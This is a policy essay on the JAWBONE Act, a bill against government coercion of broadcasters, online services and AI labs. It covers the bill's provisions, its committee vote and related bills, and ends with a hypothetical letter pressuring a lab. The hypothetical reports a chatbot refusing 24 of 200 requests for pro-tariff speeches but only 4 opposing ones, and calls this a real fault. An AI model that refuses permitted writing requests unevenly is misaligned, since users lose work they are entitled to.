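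The JAWBONE Act, from Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Ron Wyden, comes closest to creating such a right. It would address complaints from both parties. Cruz accuses the Biden administration of having "weaponized" a homeland security agency in its dealings with technology companies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026), while Democrats point to Brendan Carr's threats against broadcasters. Cruz has criticized Carr too, warning that this kind of power "will end up bad for conservatives", as quoted in AEI's *The JAWBONE Act*.

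As introduced in June, the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) would do the following:

- Forbid federal agencies and employees to coerce a broadcaster, online service or AI provider into changing lawful speech. Coercion includes harmful action, a threat of it, or a hint. Courts would weigh such things as the official's tone, whether the message was private, and whether it led the company to break its own policies.
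- Let people and companies sue for their losses and legal costs, but not for punitive damages.
- Let a court allow 30 days of evidence-gathering, extendable once, before it decides whether to dismiss a case for lack of standing. The users in *Murthy* lost on that ground.
- Require agencies to report their communications with these companies about speech at least every 120 days. A public website would summarize each one and identify any request to change content.
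- Give companies a way to complain through the same website. Valid complaints would go within 15 days to the agency's inspector general and to senior members of both parties on two congressional committees.

A log of officials' requests to labs may matter more than lawsuits, because a lab that wants to stay on good terms with the government will not disclose the pressure itself. EFF notes that the public, and even the people affected, can't always tell what happened when officials press a company.

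But the log would leave out lawful investigations, so an FTC demand for a lab's system prompts might never appear there. It also depends partly on employees reporting their own messages, with an inspector general's audit at least every two years. Critics could also cite the log as proof of a conspiracy, since a harmless email about a factual error might look suspicious when summarized in one line on a government website.

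The bill's exception for investigations creates a similar problem. The ban does not cover lawful investigations that respect the First Amendment, so an official could present a demand for friendlier answers as a consumer protection investigation, but the government would have to prove that the exception applied.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill 18 to 10 on September 16, with three Democrats joining the Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). The committee's version exempts only investigations under federal law, while the original also exempted those under state law. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that an Energy Department employee might break the law by asking a lab to stop its model from explaining uranium enrichment, because no federal AI standard backs such a request. Cruz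 disagreed but promised to work with her on it. Cantwell's amendment to remove AI providers and the log from the bill failed 15 to 13.

NetChoice praised the bill, and the Knight First Amendment Institute urged the Senate to pass it quickly (*Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning*, 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

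Two other bills overlap with it. S.66 would add agencies' contacts with internet companies about users' posts to an existing official report, according to a summary on Congress.wiki. A bill from Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, would remove a platform's protection from lawsuits if the platform based content decisions on government communications, except for legitimate law enforcement or national security purposes. It would give companies a reason to resist officials, but it would also punish those that gave in to threats.

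### One letter under each arrangement

Suppose a senior official at a federal department writes privately to a lab that sells the department a chatbot. He complains that the lab's public chatbot refused to write a speech supporting the president's tariffs, and that it tells users most economists expect tariffs to raise prices. He wants both corrected within 30 days, and mentions that the department will soon decide whether to renew the lab's contract.

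The lab should first check whether he is right. It asks the model for 200 speeches supporting the tariffs and 200 opposing them, and the model refuses 24 of the first group and 4 of the second. So he has found a real fault. His other complaint is mistaken, because most economists do expect tariffs to raise prices. The lab ought to fix the refusals and leave the economics alone, but each arrangement gives it different reasons to do so:

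- **Current law.** The lab could refuse and go to court if it lost the contract for that reason. It could also make both changes and tell nobody, which would be cheaper.
- **An industry council.** The lab could ask the council for a ruling and cite it in its reply. The official would be free to ignore it, and the 30 days might run out first.
- **A neutrality duty.** The complaint would go to an agency. The refusals would probably violate the rule, and the lab might soften its answer on prices to avoid arguing about that as well.
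- **Required disclosure.** If the lab added an instruction to say that economists are divided, readers would see it in the system prompt. They would not see the same change made through post-training. The lab would also have to publish the 24 refusals, and campaigners could cite them as proof of bias long after it had fixed the problem.
- **Independent evaluation.** An evaluator could confirm the fault and support the lab on the economics, provided the official accepted the evaluator as fair.
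- **User choice and competition.** The lab could offer a setting for persuasive writing, and frustrated users could try another chatbot. Neither would protect the contract, since the department could switch suppliers too.

Under the JAWBONE Act, the lab could complain to the inspector general or sue. The department may give instructions about the chatbot it uses itself, but this letter is about the public one. The letter was also private and mentioned a consequence, which would count against the official. The accurate information about refusals would count somewhat in his favor.

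If the lab gave in quietly, the department would still have to report the letter. But a letter sent on March 1 might not enter the reporting system until June 29, while the lab could rewrite its system prompt the afternoon the letter arrived. The bill also covers only federal officials, so if a state attorney general had sent the letter, the bill would neither require a report nor let the lab sue.
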